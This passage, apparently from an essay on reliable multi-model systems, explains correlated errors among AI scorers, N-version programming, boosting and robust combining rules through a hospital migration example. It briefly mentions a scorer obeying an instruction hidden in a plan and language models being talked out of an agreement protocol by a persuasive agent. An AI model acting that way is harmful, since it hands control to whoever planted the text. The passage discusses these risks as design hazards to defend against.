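This calculation requires the correlation between the hidden scores. The correlation between right-or-wrong results averaged 0.53, but the hidden scores needed a correlation of 0.78 to produce it, because reducing a score to right or wrong discards information. Chen found that using 0.53, as an earlier version of the analysis had mistakenly done, gave a predicted all-fail rate of 0.16% and made the real rate look 32 times too high.

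Even the corrected factor of two and a half is based on only 17 problems, and its 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.4. A mistake in the answer key or the grading program could also make it look as if every model had failed a problem. Chen found that an earlier grading program misread some models' answers and had to regrade the outputs. With so few cases, a designer can and should read each of them.

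The result also appears on other problem sets, which makes it more convincing. All 67 models failed on 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems. On a set of 63 competitive programming problems, all 18 models failed on 5 (7.9%).

The format of the questions also made a large difference. Chen found no failures common to all models on 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, but with dozens of models and only a few options, some model will probably pick the right one by luck. When 18 models had to answer 79 of the same questions in their own words, they all failed on 10, or 12.7%. Five AI judges graded these answers, and the rate ranged from 3.8% if one judge's approval was enough to 24.1% if all five had to approve. The hospital should therefore test its models on the kind of output it will use. If they will write conversion scripts, a multiple-choice test about databases could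 greatly understate their all-fail rate.

Measuring a small all-fail rate takes many more cases than measuring correlation. If the true rate is β, the chance of seeing no such failure in *N* independent cases is (1 − β)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when β is about 3/*N*, so if no all-fail case appears in *N* cases, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*N*. A hospital that tests 300 plans and finds none on which all five scorers fail can therefore claim an all-fail rate below 1%. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, it would need to test 30,000 plans and find no such failure.

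### What agreement can reveal without known answers

Once the system is in use, the hospital will rarely have known answers to compare against, but it can still see whether the components agree. If they disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but they may agree only because they have all made the same mistake.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two quantities. *Joint failure* is the chance that two models are both wrong, given that at least one is. *Error agreement* is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 20 questions, both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 6. Joint failure is then 10/20 and error agreement is 6/10. Their product, 6/20, is the share of the 20 questions on which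 comparing the two answers would not reveal an error.

Yes-or-no questions leave no room for different wrong answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study this case: two models each judge whether a claim is true, and both accept a claim that is false. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with error correlation ρ, then the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

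*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

This is the earlier formula for ρ, rearranged. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The overlap reaches its maximum of 5% when the weaker model makes every error that the better one makes. The correlation is then only 0.69, because two models with different error rates cannot have perfectly correlated errors. The weaker model can therefore miss all of the better model's errors even when the correlation is well below 1.

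### Asking about a claim and its opposite

The formula requires known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that works without them. They give each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one of the claims is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

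Their example uses 100 such pairs. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The real rate of shared error is 10%, but the test detects only 6%. The test can't overstate the rate as long as each pair contains one true claim and one false one.

This check can miss errors that both models make. Suppose "smaller" is true, but both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Their verdicts are consistent and agree with each other, but they are wrong. If nobody knew which claim was true, the verdicts alone couldn't show whether the models were both right or both wrong. Finding the error would require other information about which claim is true.

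Gorbett and colleagues tried the test on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. At their ordinary settings, the models answered yes too often, so they often accepted both claims, and the test caught 71% to 98% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. After a correction for this bias, the test caught 30% to 78%.

On three datasets of reading questions and film reviews, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after the same correction. Without known answers, the test could certify a risk of only 2% to 11%. A designer who treated the certified figure as the whole risk would badly underestimate it.

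The test becomes less useful as components become more consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. The probes shared fewer errors than the models' own answers did, mainly because they were more accurate. But they were trained on both claims in each pair and rarely contradicted themselves. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the test certified only 5% of the errors shared by one type of probe. In 73% of those shared errors, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

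The hospital could still use the test before deployment, for example by asking its scorers about "this script preserves every allergy record" and "this script loses or changes at least one allergy record". The statements in each pair would have to contradict each other. "This script preserves every allergy record" and "this script loses some prescriptions" can both be true, so two scorers that accepted both might be right.

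Some statistical methods estimate each component's accuracy from patterns of agreement. One is the Dawid–Skene method, which Kohli used to weight votes. It assumes that errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, so it can count agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on shared error, but on film reviews the real shared error exceeded that limit for most pairs of models. The method is least reliable when errors are strongly correlated, which is also when the designer most needs it.

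A designer can use unlabelled data to decide which agreed answers to check first, though not to measure the total shared error. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes had accepted by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Of the least certain tenth, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. Staff who started there would find errors about twice as fast as staff who checked at random, but they would still miss the errors about which both probes were confident.

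### Checking a claim about eleven agents

These formulas show that *The Six Sigma Agent* overstates how much error correlation step-by-step voting can tolerate. The paper aims for at most 3.4 failures per million steps, a target from manufacturing known as Six Sigma. It calculates that eleven agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could meet this target with an error correlation of up to about 0.99. But at a correlation of 1 the agents always fail together, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time, and at 0.99 it is wrong almost as often.

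Their own formula gives a quite different answer. It assumes that with probability ρ all the agents share the same fate, right or wrong together, and that otherwise their errors are independent:

failure rate = (1 − ρ)*I* + ρ*p*

Here *p* is one agent's error rate and *I* is the failure rate of a majority of independent agents. For eleven agents with 5% error, *I* is about 5.8 per million. At a correlation ρ of 0.1, the term ρ*p* alone is 0.5%, or 5,000 failures per million steps, which is nearly 1,500 times the target.

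The mistake is in the algebra. If *T* is the target, the highest correlation that meets it is

(*T* − *I*)/(*p* − *I*)

The published formula has *p* − *T* in the numerator, which gives one minus the right answer. With eleven agents, *T* − *I* is negative, because even fully independent agents would fail as a group more than 3.4 times per million. Thirteen independent agents would fail about once per million, which meets the target, but thirteen agents would miss it if their correlation exceeded about 0.00005.

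*The Six Sigma Agent* reports a measured correlation of about 0.08 between agents built on different model families. At that correlation, the formula predicts a failure rate of 0.51% for five agents and 0.40% for thirteen. The eight extra agents would help little because the agents share nearly all the remaining failures.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because pairwise correlation does not determine how often a majority fails. The designers present their formula as an upper limit for any group of agents with a given correlation, but some groups can exceed it. Suppose that exactly six of the eleven agents are wrong on 2.7% of steps, exactly one is wrong on 39%, and none is wrong on the rest, with the errors spread evenly among the agents. Each agent is still wrong 5% of the time, and each pair still has a correlation of 0.1. If the six wrong agents give the same answer, the majority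 is wrong on 2.7% of steps, about five times the supposed limit.

An appendix derives the failure rates from the formula for independent errors, so the headline result of 3.4 failures per million does not show how often the agents fail together. The designers acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias common to all the agents. To support the target with thirteen agents, they would have to show that such shared failures occur on fewer than about 2.4 steps per million. By the 3/*N* rule, they would need to test well over a million steps with known answers and observe no shared failures.

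## Choose components that fail differently

If components share too many failures, a designer can look for ones that fail on different cases. Software engineers have worked on this since the late 1970s, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one, so engineers mostly reserved the method for safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap.

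When five models write different scripts to convert the allergy records, the method would also let the hospital run all five on each patient's record and vote on the converted records, which should match. This works well if the scripts fail on different patients.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then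 ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. At these failure rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures were independent. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

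Versions from the two universities failed on some of the same inputs, so bad habits picked up at one university can't explain all the shared failures. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. The specification did not cause the mistake, and Knight and Leveson could not see how anyone would have prevented it.

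Voting still cut the average failure rate from about 700 inputs per million for a single version to about 40 for a majority vote of three. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one input per million. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of the one group that a designer builds.

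Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming as they practised it. They said the program was too small, the testing inadequate and the rules for isolating programmers too loose. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. They also found no evidence that the critics had ever tested for independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, can make programs fail on the same input. The critics' specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ.

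Knight and Leveson accepted that using students was a weakness of their experiment, though their critics' experiments shared it. One of Knight and Leveson's programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, and the failures in that programmer's version correlated with those in a version written by a student who had none.

A later experiment led by NASA is better evidence than either side's arguments. It produced 20 versions at four universities, using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and again the versions did not fail independently. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the paper on it (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Voting also reduced failures here, from 0.6% of inputs for single versions to 0.02% for groups of three.

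So the experiments support using several versions, but not multiplying their failure rates to work out how often all of them will fail. That calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the low failure rates required of the most critical systems. Aviation regulators, for example, want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

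### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that shared failures arise even if teams work in isolation, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The students could therefore have failed on the same inputs without influencing each other.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. If two teams work separately, the probability that both versions fail on that particular input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

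P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. But when one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other version has a 10% chance of failing too. Both therefore fail on one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

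The error correlation in this example is only about 0.1, yet it accounts for almost all of the joint failures.

Eckhardt and Lee also found that adding versions does not always help if a majority of versions would fail on some inputs. Suppose, in the same example, that versions also fail 60% of the time on a further 0.1% of inputs. One version now fails on 16 inputs in 10,000, a majority vote of three on 9.3, and a majority vote of seven on 7.4. The rate then rises to 8.5 with 25 versions and approaches 10 as more are added. This happens because adding versions gradually removes the failures on the moderately hard inputs, while failure on the hardest ones approaches certainty.

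### Make the hard cases different

The difficulty of an input depends partly on how people write the program. Someone who compares angles may go wrong on inputs that cause no trouble for someone who compares slopes. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, then

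P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for hardware.

To see how much difference is necessary, suppose each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, on which it fails 10% of the time:

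| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

Methods that fail independently have an overlap of 1%, the level expected by chance. Only very different methods reach that level, but even an overlap of 50% halves the number of joint failures.

Nobody knows θ_A and θ_B in advance, and estimating them would require many versions written by each method. But by a standard inequality, the formula implies that the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is at most the geometric mean of the rates for two A versions and for two B versions. If two A versions fail together 100 times per million inputs and two B versions 400 times, an A and a B fail together at most 200 times. A designer who can't tell which method is better therefore does no worse, on average, with one of each than with two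 of the worse kind, provided the system needs only one working version.

### Resampling and new prompts

Repeated samples from one model are the least different components a designer can use. This is the case Eckhardt and Lee described, with θ(*x*) as the model's chance of failing on question *x*. The samples are independent for any one question, but all are more likely to fail on the same questions.

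Since averaging reduces variance but not bias, as Hägele and colleagues found with o4-mini, the benefit depends on how much of the error is variance. If that share is *v*, the fraction of the error that remains after averaging *n* samples is

1 − *v* + *v*/*n*

For the scorer in the first section, *v* is 69%, so no number of ratings can bring the error below 31% of its original level.

Hägele and colleagues measured this share on science questions, general-knowledge questions and programming tasks, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The share was larger when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models had a smaller share on easy questions but the same or a larger share on the hardest. Resampling should therefore help more with a long, difficult analysis than with a simple question that the model gets wrong. The hospital could easily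 check this by having a scorer rate some plans of known worth thirty times each.

Changing the prompt goes a little further. An old experiment with conventional software suggests that the benefit will vary widely from one error to another. Littlewood and colleagues describe how Ammann and Knight took the programs from the 27-version experiment and, when one failed, reran it on a slightly different input. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

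*SynthAVE* provides a direct comparison between changing a language model's prompt and changing the model itself. It created 21 judges by giving seven models from different companies three substantially different prompts each: plain instructions, a structured format with examples, and an assigned role with detailed guidelines. The judges decided whether a product description supported a claim about the product, such as its colour. The average error correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. At those correlations, the effective number is about 1.5 for three prompts with one model and about 1.8 for three different models.

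The accuracy figures are consistent with this. A single judge was right 88.0% of the time on average. A vote among three prompts for one model raised that to 89.9%, and a vote among three models with the same prompt raised it to 91.8%, at about the same cost. These figures are probably a little too high, because experts mainly checked the labels that the panel disagreed with. This should affect the comparison less, since both kinds of panel were scored against the same labels.

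### Other model families

A correlation of 0.34 between models from different companies is still high. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the reasons in a much larger collection of models. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair, they calculated how often the two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

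When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement there, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8.

More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that two Helm models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points on Helm. So if the hospital picks the top model from each of five companies, its components may be less different than they appear. For example, a Google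 model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Errors in the answer key may explain some of this agreement. If the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer and the leaderboard will mark them all wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors, so they would also make agreement rise with accuracy. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the results with human ratings.

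These figures also do not show how often two models are both wrong. Accurate models can be better components even if their errors are more alike. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions can both be wrong on at most 10%, while two that are each wrong on 40% would both be wrong on 16% even if their errors were independent. The hospital should therefore also compare how often each pair of scorers is wrong together.

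Model family matters when choosing the model that drafts the plans as well as the scorers. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the key for judging other models inflated the scores of those less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own company, because any mistake they shared with the judge counted as correct. The hospital should therefore avoid scoring plans with a model closely related to the one that wrote them.

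### Other training data

Models from different companies may still learn from much of the same text. In epidemic forecasting, components that look different can make similar errors because they rely on the same data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combined forecasts from dozens of research groups. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) found that the errors some of these models made when forecasting cases had an average correlation of about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three clusters, the average within a cluster was 0.82.

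Dudley and Eisenberg blame shared methods and shared data. Some groups simulated how the disease spreads, some extrapolated statistical trends and some trained neural networks, but nearly all relied on the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Only a few added other information, such as people's movements, internet searches or virus levels in wastewater. The explanation is plausible, but Dudley and Eisenberg did not test it by giving otherwise identical models different data.

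The combined forecast of deaths was only slightly better than the best single model. Its average error was 66% of that of a naive forecast, which assumes the latest figure will continue, while the best single model's was 67%. For influenza, the CDC's combined forecast came second in 2021 and fifth out of 17 in 2022. Comparing the combination with the best models makes combining look worse than it is, because nobody knows beforehand which model will be best. The median model's error in forecasting deaths was 87% of the naive forecast's, so the combination was much better than a typical model.

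The hospital should vary what its scorers learn from, not only who builds them. It could train one scorer on reports of failed migrations, another on plans its own staff have rated, and a third on the results of trial runs. If all three start from the same general-purpose model, they will still share most of their training.

### Checks of another kind

The hospital's five scorers all read the same document, so a long description of a useless backup can mislead them all. A sixth scorer from a new company, trained on new data, might well be misled too. The staff could instead try to restore the backup on a spare machine, where the quality of the writing doesn't affect the result.

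Littlewood and colleagues call this approach *functional diversity*. Engineers use subsystems that differ as much as possible in their inputs, technology and operating principles. An aircraft, for example, may have instruments that estimate its speed or altitude from different physical effects. There is then no particular reason for an error in one kind of measurement to coincide with an error in another.

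A proof checker is a similar option for software. This program takes a precise statement, such as "this script copies every allergy record without changing it", and a proposed proof, then checks by fixed rules that each step follows from earlier ones. A language model can write the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid step however persuasive it looks. The checker would accept a false statement only if it had a bug that affected this particular proof.

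The more likely failure is a true statement that leaves something out. If the staff forget that some allergies are in a free-text field, they may prove that the script copies the main allergy table perfectly and still lose those records. Scorers given the same incomplete description may miss the problem too. Physical tests are limited in the same way, since a successful restoration shows only that one backup worked on one machine on one day.

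Such checks also tend to be narrower than a scorer's rating. A proof about allergy records doesn't show how long the migration will take. Averaging its result with five ratings of the whole plan would make little sense, and in a simple vote, the five scorers could outvote it. The hospital would do better to reject any plan that fails the proof or the restoration test, and use the scorers to compare the rest.

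### When a weaker component is worth adding

Unusual components are often worse ones. The most accurate scorers may all come from the same few families, while the one that errs differently may be an older model or one trained on very little data. For averages, the designer can calculate whether the difference is worth the loss of quality. If two unbiased scorers have error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and error correlation ρ, their mean has variance

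(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4

Suppose the hospital already has a scorer whose errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and is considering three others:

| Second scorer | Its standard deviation | Correlation with the first | Standard deviation of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.0 |
| Equally good but similar | 15 | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Slightly worse but different | 18 | 0.2 | 12.8 |
| Much worse but different | 30 | 0.2 | 18.1 |

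The slightly worse scorer is the best choice, and the much worse one makes the mean less accurate than the first scorer alone. The hospital could still benefit slightly from the much worse scorer by giving it only a seventh of the weight, which would lower the standard deviation to 14.3. In general, a worse scorer can help at some positive weight if ρ is less than σ₁/σ₂. But the designer has to estimate these weights from data, and estimation errors can outweigh such a small gain. When Kohli weighted AI judges to offset their measured correlations, accuracy fell on one dataset.

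Dudley and Eisenberg make the same argument about forecasts. They propose judging a new model by how much it adds to the existing combination. As a minimum standard, they suggest that the part of its forecast that is independent of the other models must still beat the naive forecast. Otherwise a model could qualify as different just by being noisy.

*SynthAVE* shows why some minimum accuracy is necessary. Its seven models ranged from 76% to 93% accuracy. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, but the best single model with three prompts reached 92.9%. It also beat the worst combination of three models with three prompts each, which reached 91.9%. The full panel did best, at about 95%. So a designer who can use only a few judges and knows that one model is clearly better should test that model with several prompts before replacing some of those prompts with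 weaker models.

Making components different can also lower the quality of all of them. Airbus used separately developed software in the A320 and its successors. Boeing decided against this for its 777 because, as Littlewood and colleagues explain, it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. That communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements, which every version would otherwise inherit. The hospital faces a similar choice when it decides whether the people building its scorers may talk to each other. If it forbids this, the scorers may share fewer coding mistakes, but a misunderstanding about what the hospital needs is more likely to survive in all of them.

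### Train each component on the others' mistakes

So far the designer has chosen components and hoped that they would fail on different cases. *Boosting* instead trains each new component to do well where the earlier ones did badly. The best-known version is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s for yes-or-no questions.

Suppose the hospital has ten plans and knows which are safe. It trains a simple scorer on them, and the scorer misjudges three. AdaBoost then changes how much each plan counts in training. Each misjudged plan goes from a tenth of the total weight to a sixth, and each of the other seven drops to a fourteenth. The misjudged plans now make up half of the total, so a second scorer that copied the first would do no better than a coin toss under the new weights. To beat chance, it has to get some of the misjudged plans right.

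The process repeats, with the weights changing after each round. At the end, all the scorers vote. A scorer whose weighted error rate was ε gets a vote of size

½ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

so better scorers count for more and one that was no better than chance counts for nothing. Freund and Schapire proved that the share of training cases the final vote gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of

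2√(ε(1 − ε))

If every scorer has a 40% error rate under its own round's weights, each round multiplies this limit by about 0.98. The limit is 13% after 100 rounds and about 0.2% after 300. With 400 training plans, 0.2% is less than one plan, so the vote must be correct on all of them. Very weak components can thus produce a perfect result on the training cases, even if their errors are not independent.

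Instead of independence, boosting assumes that, for any weighting of the plans, a scorer can be trained that beats chance by some fixed margin. This assumption fails if every available scorer misjudges the same plan. AdaBoost keeps increasing that plan's weight, and once it makes up most of the total, no scorer can do better than chance. If none of the scorers can recognise a useless backup, more rounds of boosting will not create that ability. The designer would have to supply a new kind of component or new information, such as the result of a restoration test.

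The guarantee also covers only the training cases and depends on their labels being right. If the staff marked a dangerous plan as safe, a good scorer will appear to misjudge it. AdaBoost will then give that plan more and more weight, and later scorers will learn to repeat the staff's mistake.

For ratings and forecasts, the usual approach is to train each new component to predict the current combination's remaining error. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest something close to this for epidemic models, rewarding them for accuracy but penalising errors that correlate with those of the existing ensemble. This also depends on knowing the true outcomes. The hospital has only a few hundred plans with known results, so its staff should recheck the ones with the most weight before each round.

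## Choose a combining rule that limits a badly wrong component

Even well-chosen components sometimes produce something absurd. A scorer may misread an empty file, use the wrong scale, or obey an instruction that someone has hidden in a plan. Suppose the hospital's scorers now rate plans out of 10, and the software doesn't check the range. Four of them rate a plan at 6.8, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.3, and a fault makes the fifth return 1,000. The damage depends on the combining rule:

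| Rule | Fifth scorer returns 1,000 | Fifth scorer returns −1,000 | Fourth and fifth both return 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 205.6 | −194.4 | 404.2 |
| Median | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.1 | 7.0 | 338.0 |
| Minimum | 6.8 | −1,000 | 6.8 |

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three, so it can handle one bad score but not two on the same side. With the minimum, a single broken scorer can block any plan, but a bad plan gets a high score only if all five scorers rate it highly. That may suit a hospital whose old software still works, and designers sometimes use the minimum for the same reason when they train a model against several scorers. However, the minimum underrates plans on average, by about 17 points if the scorers are unbiased and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 15 points on the earlier 100-point scale.

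Statisticians measure this kind of resistance with the *breakdown point*. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) define it as the largest share of the values that can be replaced with anything while the result stays within fixed limits. With five scorers, it is 0 for the mean and the minimum, 1/5 for the trimmed mean, and 2/5 for the median. For any number of scorers, the median stays within fixed limits as long as fewer than half of the scores are bad.

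No rule can tolerate half the scores being badly wrong if adding 10 to every score also adds 10 to the result. Suppose three scorers give 7 and three give 1,007. The true scores could all be near 7, with three replaced, or all near 1,007, with the other three replaced. A rule that tolerated three bad scores out of six would have to give a single result near both 7 and 1,007.

The breakdown point can mislead when scores have a fixed range. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, note that prior knowledge of the range can raise the breakdown point to 1, because the result then cannot move arbitrarily far. By that standard a mean of capped scores is perfectly robust, although one broken scorer can still make the wrong plan rank first. The hospital should also work out how far one scorer can move the result within the cap.

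A minority of bad values can still shift the median, even though it can't move it arbitrarily far. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, splits the median's error into a part that shrinks as the number of values grows and a part that depends on the share of bad ones. Suppose a fifth of a very large panel returns the maximum score for everything, and the rest have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. The median is then about 5 points too high, however many scorers the hospital adds. If 45% of the panel is broken, the median is 20 points too high.

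When all the scorers work, the median wastes some information. With five such scorers, the mean has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, the trimmed mean 7.1 and the median 8.0. This is a modest loss of precision in return for protection against one scorer that returns nonsense, and the trimmed mean is a reasonable compromise if two scorers are unlikely to fail at once.

### Outputs with many numbers

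Robust averaging gets harder when each component returns a long list of numbers. Suppose a large group of components each propose 10,000 adjustments to a shared model, and a working component's error on each adjustment has a standard deviation of 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, its whole list is about √10,000 = 100 units from the right answer. Suppose also that a tenth of the components are faulty and propose values exactly 1 too high on every adjustment. Their lists are also 100 units from the right answer, so nobody can spot them by distance.

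The faulty components do far more damage because all their errors point the same way. They move the mean by 0.1 on each adjustment, or 10 units overall. Taking the median of each adjustment separately is even worse in this case, with an error of about 0.14 on each adjustment, or 14 units overall. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows that the worst-case error of such a median grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Another generalisation of the median, the Tukey median, is a point that is central from every direction. Its error does not grow in this way, but computing it is intractable in even moderately many dimensions. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 had one of these two defects.

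The algorithms that resolved the problem don't try to find every faulty output. If bad outputs err in random directions, they largely cancel and do little harm. To move the mean substantially they have to err in a common direction, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy", and a conspiracy leaves a trace. If a share ε of the outputs moves the mean by a distance δ, those outputs must on average lie at least δ/ε away in that direction. They therefore contribute at least

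ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the average squared deviation along it. In the example, the variance in the direction of the faulty outputs rises from 1 to about 900. The algorithm finds the direction with the largest variance, removes or down-weights the outputs that lie furthest along it, and repeats until no direction looks abnormal.

This needs many more outputs than a panel of models can supply. The standard guarantee requires a number proportional to the dimension divided by ε², where ε is the fraction of faulty components. For 10,000 adjustments and a tenth of the components faulty, that is about a million outputs. The guarantee also assumes that the working components scatter around the truth in a known way. A designer with five models should usually reduce each output to one number before combining, or choose one whole output.

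### Agreeing when a component tells different stories

A median protects the hospital only if every part of the system computes it from the same scores. Suppose three servers each run the combining rule in case one of them fails. If a broken scorer sends a 2 to one server and a 9 to another, the servers may calculate different medians and start carrying out different plans.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked when the working parts of a system can agree even if other parts fail arbitrarily. They required all working parts to use the same value, and if the sender is working, that value must be the one it sent. With ordinary, unsigned messages, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 parts to tolerate *f* failures.

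Three participants cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them may be faulty. For example, a controller tells servers A and B either to start or to wait. A receives "start" from the controller, but B reports that it received "wait". If B is faulty, A must start, because the working controller ordered it to. If the controller is faulty, it may have sent the two servers different orders. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must start in both. By the same reasoning, B must wait whenever the controller tells it to wait. A faulty controller can therefore make A start while B waits.

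A fourth participant solves the problem. Each of three servers passes the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it holds. If one server is faulty, the other two each hold two true copies and at most one false one. If the controller is faulty, all three servers hold the same three versions and reach the same result. Tolerating one failure this way takes nine messages, and tolerating two takes seven participants and 156 messages. Unforgeable signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 requirement, because the servers can compare orders and detect a controller that has signed two contradictory ones.

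If the hospital has one combiner it can rely on, the requirement is lower: a median survives two broken scorers out of five.

Participants can agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method ensures only that every working processor uses the same ones. If all the participants are language models that consider the useless backup sound, they will easily agree that it is. The proofs also assume that working participants follow the procedure whatever messages they receive, which is doubtful for language models because a persuasive agent can convince them to abandon it.

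### When opposite errors do not cancel

Limiting bad scores does not help if the combined output is harmful. Suppose a delivery robot meets a bed in a hospital corridor. One component proposes to pass a metre to the left of it, and another a metre to the right. Either would work, but their average sends the robot into the bed.

A vote can fail in the same way. Suppose three migration plans each include a different backup, one on tape, one in the cloud and one on a second server. If the hospital decides each feature by majority vote, each backup loses two to one, and the resulting plan has no backup even though every component proposed one. Voting on whole plans would avoid this.

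Dosing errors also fail to cancel when they affect different patients. Suppose two patients each need 100 mg of a drug, and a system gives one 150 mg and the other 50 mg. The average dose is right, but both patients are harmed. If two components had proposed 150 mg and 50 mg for the same patient, averaging the proposals before giving the drug would have produced the right dose.

In each case, the consequences are not linear in the error, so one patient's underdose does not make up for the other's overdose. Suppose harm grows with the square of the error. Each patient then suffers 50² = 2,500 units of harm, so the average harm is 2,500 even though the average error is zero. When harm curves upwards everywhere, as it does here, averaging the proposals for a single case can never do more harm than the proposals would do on average. For the robot, harm peaks between two safe routes, so the average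 route can be worse than every proposed route. A designer can test for this by checking whether the midpoint of two acceptable outputs is also acceptable.

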